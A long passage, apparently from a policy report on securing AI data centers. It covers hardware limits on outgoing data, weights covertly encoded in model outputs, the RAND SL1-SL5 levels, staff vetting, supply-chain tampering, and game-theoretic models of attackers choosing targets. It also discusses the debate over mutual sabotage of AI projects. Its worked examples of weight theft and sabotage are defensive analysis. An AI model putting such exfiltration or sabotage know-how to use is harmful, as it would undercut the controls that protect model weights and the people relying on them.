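| 1% a year (about 2.5 kilobits per second) | 100 years | 10 years |

The limit on outgoing data should be in hardware, such as a cable or device that can't carry data any faster, because an intruder with an administrator's account could change a software setting. A hardware limit works even if nobody foresaw the method or notices the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no thief can have taken more than 10 gigabytes.

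Legitimate users share the same limit. If each user receives text at 200 characters a second, with one byte per character, 1 megabit per second serves about 625 people at once, and the 5% limit serves eight. An owner could serve more people by running copies at many sites, each with its own limit, but an attacker who controlled 100 such sites could take a different part of the model from each and have all of it in about 73 days.

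These figures help explain a heated disagreement that Nevo and colleagues report among their experts. Some thought output limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive. Both groups can be right about different sites. A limit barely affects a training site, which sends out few results, but a public chatbot with millions of users could not operate under one.

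Compression would ease the conflict, because text shrinks far more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes keeping the strongest model behind a strict limit and letting it give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model outside. The weaker model would then write the full reply, and an attacker who stole it would not get the strongest model.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying out a drive. A one-terabyte memory card is the size of a fingernail, and carrying it to the gate in ten minutes moves data at 13 gigabits per second, not counting the time to copy the data. Owners therefore have to disable USB ports, keep phones and storage devices away from the machines, and search people. Owners themselves sometimes need to move a full model to another site. Thiergart and colleagues would require an encrypted drive for this, which then needs guarding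 on the road.

A limit also does little to protect secrets small enough to pass on in a conversation, such as a new model design. A rival can train its own model on the answers a protected model gives paying customers. A limit does nothing to stop a saboteur, who doesn't need to take anything out.

If an owner can't set the limit low enough, the next best option is to look for weights hidden in normal traffic. An intruder who controls a server could encode pieces of the model in replies that look ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on the model's output to detect this. The checks are meant to slow a covert theft from minutes and hours to days and years.

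### People and suppliers

Each additional copy of the weights also has to be protected. At SL2, Nevo and colleagues would still let researchers copy a model to another server. At SL3, the weights stay in a few central places, only 20 people can make copies, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Everyone else uses software that runs the model without giving them access to the weights.

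Such software is hard to write safely. Even a function that reads out only one weight could leak a whole model if someone called it a trillion times. Many popular tools for finding faults in models or studying how they work give users full access to the weights, so a company at SL3 would have to replace or restrict these tools.

Two-person approval protects against a single dishonest employee or a single stolen account. An intruder who controls several employees' computers could still propose a change and approve it overnight. SL4 therefore adds a wait of at least 24 hours, during which other staff can see and block the change. A company can also split a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can decrypt the weights alone.

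How much it helps to require two people depends on how independent they are. If one employee in a hundred would help a thief and pairs are random, both partners would help in one pair out of 10,000. A dishonest employee who can choose a partner, or who knows the partner's password, is much more likely to succeed. US government guidance suggests rotating the duty for this reason.

Vetting is meant to reduce the number of dishonest employees. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five levels by access to the weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. The most sensitive jobs also require verified interviews with the person and with references, close monitoring and restrictions after leaving the company. Only people at the top level may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and they must enter in groups of at least two.

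A private employer can't search government records the way a clearance investigator can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a foreign intelligence service. Watching employees' behavior after hiring has limits too. In a US Department of Defense report cited by Nevo and colleagues, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, which leaves about 60% with no recorded warning.

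Companies can also vet equipment and software through supply-chain checks. They can buy only from suppliers they have reviewed, hold those suppliers' subcontractors to the same rules, X-ray components, and test whether chips reject unsigned software. They usually test only a sample, which is more likely to catch a bad factory batch than a few carefully placed chips. If someone has altered ten chips in a shipment of 100,000, testing 100 at random has about a 1% chance of finding even one. An attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing can also bypass every protection that depends on that chip, including the start-up check and confidential computing.

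Training data also comes from outside and may contain poisoned examples. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all external data in a separate staging area until software has screened it, with people reviewing what the software flags. They admit that no current screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

### Where the five levels come from

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people for the 2024 RAND study that introduced SL1 to SL5. Fourteen were senior or security staff at leading AI companies, four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, six were government security specialists, six were from the security industry, and two were specialists in insider threats.

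With the experts' help, the researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. They included a method if they found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public. The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, and revised their estimates in later rounds and workshops. The researchers generally placed each protective measure at the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could realistically use the method it counters. Eight methods were feasible only for states, which is one reason SL4 and SL5 require so much more than SL3.

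| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with some skill, several days, $1,000 | Two-step login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Few copies, two-person approval, staff screening, two independent layers |
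| SL4 | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, state resources | Hardware limit on output, confidential computing, about 100 security staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state resources | Isolated network or sealed hardware for weights, nobody alone with the system, eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails. This demanding rule addresses the risk that one stolen account could open several layers at once.

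Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". They did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A company could put a model on an isolated network, but then it couldn't use the model to serve customers. To make that possible, they proposed sealed devices that hold the weights, run the model and have no function for releasing the weights. They knew of no such device, and expected that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to meet all the requirements for SL5.

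The levels rate protection only against theft of model weights, not against sabotage or outages, so a site could meet every SL5 requirement and still lose power if someone destroyed its substation.

### Protection in 2026

Outsiders know little about how well any AI company protects its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that security varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime groups and insiders (SL3), while others have made no public commitment on security. These commitments are only statements of intent. In May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that no company had said so publicly.

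The task force is a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants AI companies to be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and national security officials. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the group's first version of a standard. It concentrates on buildings, chips and staff programs because these take the longest. Chip designers, for example, have to include security features before a design goes to the factory. The draft acknowledges security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI but says this does not imply endorsement, so neither company has promised to build what it describes.

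Government standards are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft titled *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security AI data centers, and it offers a gap analysis with basic recommendations. For a workshop that month, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Private companies can still choose not to follow any of these standards.

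The harshest assessment of US sites is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by two brothers at the consulting firm Gladstone AI. It draws on interviews and covers the security of sites, suppliers, chips and staff. It is also the source for the $20,000 attack that could idle a $2 billion site. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch': Report details new national security threat posed by China*, which relays TIME's account, adds the warning that factories in China make most or all of certain key components.

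That dependence gives China's government an opportunity to tamper with equipment and to withhold spare parts in a crisis, but it isn't evidence that anyone has tampered. Harris and Harris also randomized the length of their redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much is missing, though this is a responsible way to publish a list of weaknesses.

### How far to trust the experts

Expert judgment is useful because public cases are a poor sample. Many of the national security experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed for the RAND study said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. People who have run or investigated such attacks know things that no database contains. Interviews can also show where specialists agree. The experts in the RAND study mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, weaker attackers and what SL1 and SL2 should require.

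The experts disagreed about the levels that matter most for a determined attacker. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to the most capable states. Averaging opinions this far apart gives a middle value that few experts may hold.

The scores are also easy to misread. They describe a single operation against an average technology company, but a company may face many operations. If ten independent operations each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. For its later study of algorithmic insights, RAND asked experts for yes-or-no answers and converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score in that study may mean that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that they thought it was likely.

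Some of the numbers in the benchmarks look more precise than they are. RAND explains why stronger attackers call for more layers, but it offers no calculation showing that a site needs eight rather than six. At SL3, Nevo and colleagues recommend extensive screening of people with access to weights every six months. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for a much stronger attacker, recommend repeating it every 13 months, with constant monitoring in between. Both intervals are reasonable guesses. The ratings also depend on which experts are asked. In the 2026 study, people from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether shielded rooms and similar measures were worth the cost, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential. The experts in 2024 agreed that insiders were a major danger, but only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats.

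Real events have not settled these disagreements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This could be because the defenses are good, because few capable attackers have tried, or because thefts went unnoticed. The many documents that now use RAND's levels don't add independent support, because they borrow the scale and often its reasoning. A better test would be to build a site to a given level, let a well-funded team attack it for months, and publish how far the team got.

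### Whether SL5 is within reach

Optimistic experts have offered a plan and part of a design. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site for running finished models that engineers could build today from proven technology, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. Government could supply much of what companies lack, including what Thiergart and colleagues mention: stronger encryption devices, access to trusted chip factories, shared intelligence and legal authority for deeper vetting.

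For security, the sites in RAND's design would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. These restrictions conflict with the needs of a company that updates its models every few weeks and serves millions of people.

Research would slow down too. The SL5 draft requires every program to be tested and signed before it runs where the weights are, so programmers can't write and run code there interactively. The weights also have to stay in one building unless a courier carries them on an encrypted drive. Companies that now link distant data centers to train a single model might have to stop. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead exchange their updates once a day on physical drives.

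Competition works against these protections. SecurityWeek, reporting an analysis by Lava Labs, describes builders who accept processors with weaker isolation because better ones are scarce. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that shutting down machines to contain a suspected intrusion wastes expensive computing time. Security teams will therefore find it hard to justify stopping a training run on suspicion alone. The paper also notes that monitoring tools from ordinary offices may not keep up with an AI site's traffic.

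The pessimists are therefore probably right about companies that compete on speed and pay for their own security. SL5 looks more achievable for a few models that a government considers dangerous enough to isolate, if the government shares the cost and accepts slower work. Even then, RAND defines an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, whereas it describes SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers.

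## What mathematical models say about an attacker who picks the weakest target

Response times and security levels describe one site or company at a time. A determined attacker can often choose among several sites, so protecting one changes the danger to the others. Economists and operations researchers study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Much of their work followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US government had to divide a budget among far more targets than it could guard. The researchers wrote about cities, ports and airlines, but their calculations also apply to data centers because they require only a list of targets, a budget and an attacker.

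### Chance and choice

A wall around one data center may well send an attacker to another, though it doesn't make a flood there any more likely. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, gives the example of a US program to screen shipping containers at the foreign ports that send 80% of them. The program could help a great deal if attackers kept using the same ports, but not at all if they moved to the ports that send the other 20%.

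Standard risk analysis gives each bad event a probability. Rios and Rios Insua describe critics who warn against treating terrorists' actions as random events in this way. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) quotes the 9/11 Commission's finding that "the terrorists analyze defenses. They plan accordingly."

The best way to spend a security budget also depends on whether the threat is chance or an adversary. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved both cases under the simple assumption that each dollar reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. They found that the owner should concentrate money on the sites where it reduces expected damage the most when the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites when facing an adversary.

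A small example shows why. A company owns a large, a medium and a small site, worth 100, 60 and 30. An attack on an unprotected site succeeds with probability 0.8, and each unit of money spent on a site cuts the remaining chance by 63%. If the company spends *x* on a site worth *v*, the expected loss from an attack there is

*v* × 0.8 × e^(−*x*).

The company spends first. The attacker sees where the money went and strikes the site with the highest expected loss, so the company's task is to make the highest of the three losses as low as possible.

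With no protection, the expected losses are 80, 48 and 24, and the attacker strikes the large site. If the company puts both of its two units there, the expected loss at that site falls to 10.8, but the attacker moves to the medium site, where it is still 48. A manager who looked only at the large site would report a reduction of 69, when the company's expected loss had fallen by 32. The first 0.51 units achieved that entire reduction by bringing the large site down to 48, and the other 1.49 had no further effect.

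The company does better by always spending on whichever site currently has the highest expected loss. It puts 0.51 units into the large site, then splits the next 1.39 equally between the large and medium sites until the expected loss at each falls to 24, and splits the rest equally among all three. The large site ends up with about 1.24 units, the medium site with 0.73 and the small site with 0.03. The expected loss is then about 23.2 at every site, so the attacker gains nothing by switching targets.

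Halving the loss again takes 0.69 units at each site, or 2.08 in all, which is more than the company spent to reduce it from 80 to 23.2. Each later halving costs the same 2.08 units, and the loss never reaches zero. With 100 equal sites, each halving would cost 69 units.

The best plan against a flood is different. If a flood has a 70% chance of hitting the large site, a 20% chance of hitting the medium site and a 10% chance of hitting the small site, and the same spending works equally well against water, putting both units into the large site gives an expected loss of 19.6. That is almost the lowest possible, and the even plan gives 23.2. Compared with the even plan, concentrating the money does slightly better against the flood but more than twice as badly against the attacker.

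### What the attacker wants

*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyzes this game and three extensions. One adds measures that protect every site at once, such as intelligence work. In the example, a measure that halved the attacker's chances everywhere would be worth 2.08 units of hardening. If the company had 100 equal sites, the same measure would be worth 69 units. An investigation that catches a group before it strikes, or a stock of spare transformers that can go to any site, therefore becomes more attractive as the number of sites grows. Another extension covers threats that can be natural or deliberate, such as a disease outbreak. Spare transformers likewise help after either a storm or a bombing.

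The attacker and the owner may also value the sites differently, for example when an army mainly wants to send a message. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that an owner who knows the attacker's preferences should still minimize the attacker's maximum gain. The owner then bases its spending more on the attacker's values than on its own. An attacker left with several equally good targets strikes the one whose loss harms the owner least.

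Owners rarely know an attacker's preferences. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in a paper also called *Choosing What to Protect*, assume that the attacker can see the protection but the defender can only guess what the attacker wants. They find that a site can be too secure under these conditions.

For example, a company might have a training site worth 100 to the company and a well-known headquarters worth 20. An attack has a 40% chance of success at the training site, which the company can't reduce, and a 5% chance at the headquarters. An activist values hitting the headquarters ten times as much as hitting the training site. The activist's expected gain is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 at the headquarters and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 at the training site, so the activist attacks the headquarters, and the company's expected loss is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the company then cuts the chance of success at the headquarters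 to 1%, the activist's expected gain there falls to 0.1. The activist attacks the training site instead, and the company's expected loss rises to 100 × 0.4 = 40.

The example shows that spending more on an already well-protected site can do harm as well as waste money, though it doesn't justify weakening the locks on a building full of people. This harm can't occur when the attacker and the owner agree on what each site is worth, as in the basic game, where extra protection at one site is at worst useless.

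The best allocation can also leave some sites unprotected. In the three-site example, the small site gets nothing until the budget exceeds 1.90 units. Bier used this result to criticize a US formula that guaranteed every state 0.75% of federal preparedness grants, however unlikely an attack there was.

The number of sites matters even more. Suppose an owner has *N* equal sites, each with an expected loss of 80 when unprotected, and one attack is certain. The owner must pay for protection at every site, but it reduces the loss only at the site attacked. If a unit of protection costs 1, the owner minimizes the sum of spending and expected loss by reducing the expected loss at each site to *N*. With 10 sites, the owner should spend a total of 20.8 to bring the loss down to 10. With 40 sites, the owner should spend 27.7 and accept a loss of 40. With 80 sites or more, the owner should spend nothing.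 Bier reports more generally that a single defender with enough equally attractive targets should protect none of them, unless one is much more likely than the rest to be attacked.

The largest AI campuses are few enough and expensive enough to justify protecting each one. There are many more substations, water plants and fiber routes serving them, and for those, by the same calculation, spares and quick repair are a better choice than guarding every site.

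### When hardening one site still helps

The basic game assumes an attacker who knows every site's weaknesses and doesn't care which site to strike. Many real attackers know less or prefer particular sites. The table gives the company's expected loss from three kinds of attacker under each plan.

| Plan | Picks the best target | Picks at random | Wants only the large site |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 80 | 50.7 | 80 |
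| Both units on the large site | 48 | 27.6 | 10.8 |
| Two units spread over all three | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

Hardening only the large site lowers the loss in every column, and even the best-informed attacker ends up at a less valuable target. If an attacker wants only the large site, perhaps because it holds the only copy of a particular model, concentrating the money there is much better than spreading it. If the company faces both this kind of attacker and attackers who pick the best target, concentrating is better once the first kind makes up more than about two-thirds of the total. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, modeled such mixtures because most earlier work had assumed fully strategic terrorists.

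How much society gains from protecting one target depends on how close the next target is in value to the attacker. Bier imagines a technology that makes a building invulnerable but is affordable only for buildings of more than 100 stories. Protecting those towers removes the threat if attackers want only a few famous ones, but it mostly helps the towers' owners if attackers will settle for 99 stories. A thief who wants GPUs to resell can easily switch targets, since another company's GPUs are just as good. A spy who wants one company's newest model has far fewer alternatives. Estimating how often real attackers switch requires statistics on past attacks, since no model can determine it.

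An attacker also spends money that could be used elsewhere and risks prison or retaliation. If the spending and risks amount to a loss of 20 in the three-site example, an attacker facing the even plan still gains 3.2 by striking. Another 0.44 units of protection would lower the value of attacking any site to 20, leaving the attacker nothing to gain. The owner's loss would then fall from 23.2 to zero, even though every site could still be attacked.

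The budget needed to deter an attack depends heavily on the attacker's cost. It is 6.6 units if an attack costs 5, 2.44 units if an attack costs 20, and zero if an attack costs more than 80. Bier points out that this is why countries spend little on defending themselves against allies. She adds that governments can raise the attacker's cost directly, through retaliation or sanctions, and that this may work better than hardening when there are too many targets to guard.

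Some attackers respond to better protection by trying harder. In Zhuang and Bier's model, the attacker chooses how much effort to make as well as where to strike. More protection can make the attacker give up because the attack is no longer worthwhile, or try harder to offset the lower chance of success. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models a contest whose outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, and compares each side's ratio of costs to what it has at stake. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacks continue.

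All these results depend on numbers that owners rarely have. Nobody can look up the 0.8 in the example, and testing a site reveals only some of its weaknesses. Zhuang and Bier expect their model to provide qualitative insight, not a basis for specific decisions. That is a sensible way to read the whole field. The advice to check where an attacker would go next holds over a wide range of numbers, but the advice to spend 1.24 units on one site depends on the particular numbers used.

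### Owners who depend on one another

A single company rarely controls everything that keeps its data center secure. Varian, building on work that the economist Jack Hirshleifer published in 1983, distinguishes three ways in which separate efforts can combine:

- **Total effort:** the result depends on the sum, as when several people build one city wall.
- **Weakest link:** the result depends on the smallest effort, as when each person builds one stretch of the wall and the enemy comes over the lowest.
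- **Best shot:** the result depends on the largest effort, as when there are several complete walls and only the highest matters.

When an operator keeps several copies of model weights, protection against loss is a best-shot problem, because one surviving copy is enough. Protection against theft becomes a weakest-link problem, because an attacker needs to steal only the least protected copy. Power, cooling and network connections also form a weakest-link problem, because the site stops if it loses any of them.

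Varian finds that when security depends on everyone's total effort, the party that gains most relative to its cost does all the work and the others free ride. If security instead depends on the weakest link, everyone matches the effort of the party that gains least relative to its cost, because nobody benefits from exceeding it.

Suppose an operator has 100 at stake in keeping a site running, and the supplier of its cooling controls has 25. Each pays 5 per unit of effort, and the chance that the site keeps running is 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the smaller of their two efforts. The operator would prefer enough effort for a 95% chance, but the supplier would stop at 80%, and the operator gains nothing by going further alone. Their combined payoff is highest at 92%. Moving from 80% to 92% would gain the operator 7.4 and cost the supplier 1.6, net of effort, so the operator could pay the supplier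 2 to do more and both would come out ahead.

When a system is only as reliable as its weakest supplier, adding suppliers makes it less reliable if their costs differ, since each new one may be the least willing to make an effort. Varian also shows that making one party pay the other's losses after any failure isn't generally enough to fix this. A better rule sets a standard of care and makes a party pay only if it fell short. For data centers, that supports writing specific security requirements into supplier contracts instead of relying on a general promise to cover damage.

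People may cooperate better in these situations than this suggests. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in laboratory experiments the prediction that free riding is least common with a weakest link and most common with a best shot. But the players knew the rules of the game, while a data center operator may not know which supplier is the weakest.

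One owner's carelessness can also remove another's reason to be careful. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives the example of two airlines that transfer bags to each other. A transferred bag can carry a bomb, as in 1988, when one that had arrived on another airline destroyed Pan Am flight 103. In the example, screening its own bags costs an airline 95 and removes a 10% chance of a loss of 1,000. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 20% chance that a bomb arrives from it. Each airline's expected cost is then as follows.

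| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 95 | 295 |
| Don't screen | 100 | 280 |

An airline that expects the other to screen will screen too, because it then pays 95 instead of 100. If it expects the other not to screen, it saves money by not screening either. Both outcomes are stable, but each airline pays 95 if both screen and 280 if neither does. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) find that, over a wide range of costs and risks, identical firms either all invest in security or none do, and that the incentive to invest can approach zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

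In *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, Heal and Kunreuther work out the smallest group of firms whose investment would lead all the others to invest, and show that persuading this group is also the cheapest solution. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* recommends combining regulation, insurance and outside inspections. In the data center industry, a few of the largest cloud companies might be such a group, since suppliers that met their requirements could sell the same equipment to everyone else.

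Bier reaches the opposite conclusion, that separate owners spend too much on protection. In her model, each owner's protection pushes attacks toward the others, who respond by adding more of their own. She suggests that safer mail at the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as FedEx. The two results are compatible because they describe different kinds of protection. A higher fence sends burglars to the neighbors, while keeping intruders out of a shared supplier's network also protects the supplier's other customers. Data center companies that make these decisions separately could therefore spend too much on gates and too little on securing the software they share.

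### Protection that moves at random

Unlike money, a counter-drone crew can't be divided among sites in any proportion. If the three-site company has one crew that stops any attack where it is present, and stations it permanently at the large site, the attacker attacks the medium site and the expected loss is 48.

The company can do better by choosing the crew's site at random each night, with a 62.5% chance of the large site and a 37.5% chance of the medium one. An attacker who knows these odds but not that night's choice can expect to cause a loss of 80 × 0.375 = 30 at the large site, 48 × 0.625 = 30 at the medium site and 24 at the small one. The company therefore limits the expected loss to 30 with the same crew.

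Random patrols work only if the draw stays secret. An attacker who can watch the crew arrive will strike the medium site on some nights and the large site on others, causing an average loss of 60, which is worse than the loss of 48 from leaving the crew in one place. Before adopting random patrols, an owner therefore needs to be confident that neither outsiders nor insiders can tell where the crew is.

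Researchers call these problems security games. In *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, Qian, Haskell and Tambe describe them as an established tool, but object that earlier versions assume an attacker who cares only about average gains. Some terrorist groups avoid risk. In the example, an attack has an 80% chance of success at the small site, 50% at the medium one and 30% at the large one, so a cautious group might choose the small site even though it offers less on average. That would be good for this company, but if the small site had special value to it, the company would have to change the odds.

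Random patrols depend on secrecy, but Bier finds that a defender who has spent the budget well generally gains by letting attackers see the defenses, because this deters them or steers them toward less damaging targets. She gives US air marshals as an exception. There are too few for every flight, so the government keeps secret which flights have one. Decoys are another exception, since a computer that seems to hold valuable files can waste a thief's time only if the thief doesn't know it's a decoy.

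Visible spending can also reveal a weakness. In Powell (2007), *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, the defender knows which site is easiest to damage and the attacker does not. Strengthening that site reduces the harm from an attack there, but sudden construction may reveal that the site is vulnerable. A company that found a serious flaw at one site could avoid revealing it by doing similar work at several sites at once, though this would cost more.

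### Deterrence through mutual sabotage

In these models, the defender wants the attacker to fail. But Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the world would be safer if states could reliably sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

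Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that built it and kept control could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control could endanger everyone. Rivals would fear both outcomes, so they would threaten to stop the project before it succeeded. The means, as IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes them, range from covert interference with training to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Each state would know that rushing to build superintelligence would invite sabotage, so each would hold back. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war because neither could survive it.

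This deterrence works only if the data centers remain vulnerable and rivals see the danger in time. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, points out that the deterrence assumes rivals can detect and interrupt some stage of progress, and that interrupting it would prevent superintelligence. This is a demanding assumption, because an intelligence service can see a campus from space, but the progress of the software inside is much harder to observe.

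*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, among several critics who doubt that states would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to RAND's charge that the threat is "unilateral and coercive". They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so the urge to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone approves of it, and they want stabilizing measures to make it safer. This is a good answer to doubts about motive, but a determined state could still misjudge when to act.

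*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence would slow both sides down and could be worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage were close. But it argues that deterrence would probably delay progress without permanently halting it, and could lead to military escalation. It also argues that if hardening made AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

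An attacker chooses between methods the same way it chooses between sites. Suppose a state would gain 100 by stopping a rival's project. A cyberattack has a 60% chance of success and would lose the state 1, for an expected net gain of 59. A missile strike has a 90% chance but would lose it 40 through retaliation, for an expected net gain of 50, so the state chooses the cyberattack. If the rival's hardening cuts the cyberattack's chance of success to 40%, its expected net gain falls to 39 and the missile strike becomes the better choice. But if retaliation would lose the state 60, the missile strike's expected net gain would be only 30, and the state would still choose the cyberattack. In this example, better computer security leads to a missile strike only when the attacker expects mild retaliation. Bier had similarly warned that hardening against terrorism can push attackers toward methods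 that are harder for them but more lethal.

Two RAND proposals would make AI systems more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame the danger on the belief that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on the Cold War, when missiles that could survive a first strike helped stabilize the nuclear rivalry by giving each side less reason to launch one. Data centers that could keep working through an attack, or recover quickly, would likewise make sabotage less rewarding.

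The disagreement is mainly about which danger is greater. Supporters of MAIM worry most about a race that nobody can stop, and resilient data centers would make it harder to stop. Frelinger and Mueller worry more about a war that starts because one side thinks it has to strike now. Resilience makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it does not reduce a rival's fear of what the surviving data centers will produce. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, therefore combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the United States and China. These would have to be credible enough that neither country felt it had much to gain from an attack.

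## Whether attackers moved on when other targets were hardened

Data centers have suffered too few attacks to show whether real attackers move on to the next-best target as readily as the mathematical models predict. The evidence comes from terrorism and ordinary crime, where researchers could count attacks before and after a target was hardened.

The most important figure is the share of the gain that displacement cancels. If new locks prevent 40 burglaries on one estate and 10 more happen next door, displacement has cancelled a quarter of the gain. If 40 more happen next door, it has cancelled all of the gain, and the total number of burglaries is unchanged.

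### Metal detectors and embassy walls

US airports began using metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that hijackings worldwide had averaged more than 16 a quarter before then, and that the average quickly fell by almost 11 and stayed down.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied how the mix of attacks changed, using quarterly counts of transnational terrorism (terrorism involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. After the detectors were installed, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Sandler reports 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents not involving aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. If these figures are taken at face value,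 displacement added about 1.36 attacks for every hijacking prevented.

The United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, and attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. In the long run, attackers seized fewer buildings with hostages inside but carried out more assassinations. According to Sandler, they killed more diplomats and military staff who had left the protected compounds.

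Terrorism comes in waves, so simply comparing the years before and after a policy could mislead. Time-series models deal with this by predicting each quarter's attacks from earlier ones and adding a term that switches on when the policy starts. The simplest version is

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *y*(*t* − 1) + *c* × *D*(*t*) + error.

Here *y*(*t*) is the number of attacks in quarter *t*, *b* is the share of one quarter's level that carries over to the next, and *D* is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards. The immediate change is *c*, and the lasting change is *c*/(1 − *b*) because a fall in one quarter also lowers the next. If *c* were −7 and *b* were 0.5, hijackings would drop by 7 at once and eventually by a total of 14.

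Enders and Sandler estimated such equations for several kinds of attack together, letting the count of each kind depend on past counts of the others. This helps distinguish a rise in kidnappings that began with the detectors from one already under way. It also shows which kinds of attack replace each other and which rise and fall together.

The method can't separate the effects of two causes that start in the same quarter. If kidnappings became more common in 1973 for some unrelated reason, the model's estimate of the metal detectors' effect would include that increase.

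Later work supports the general pattern, but the evidence is not very independent. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to what works in criminal justice, summarizes a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6.25 per unit of time while other attacks rose by about 6.8, so displacement more than offset the gain (about 109%). The change in total attacks was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they largely counted the same attacks.

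### Who the hijackers were

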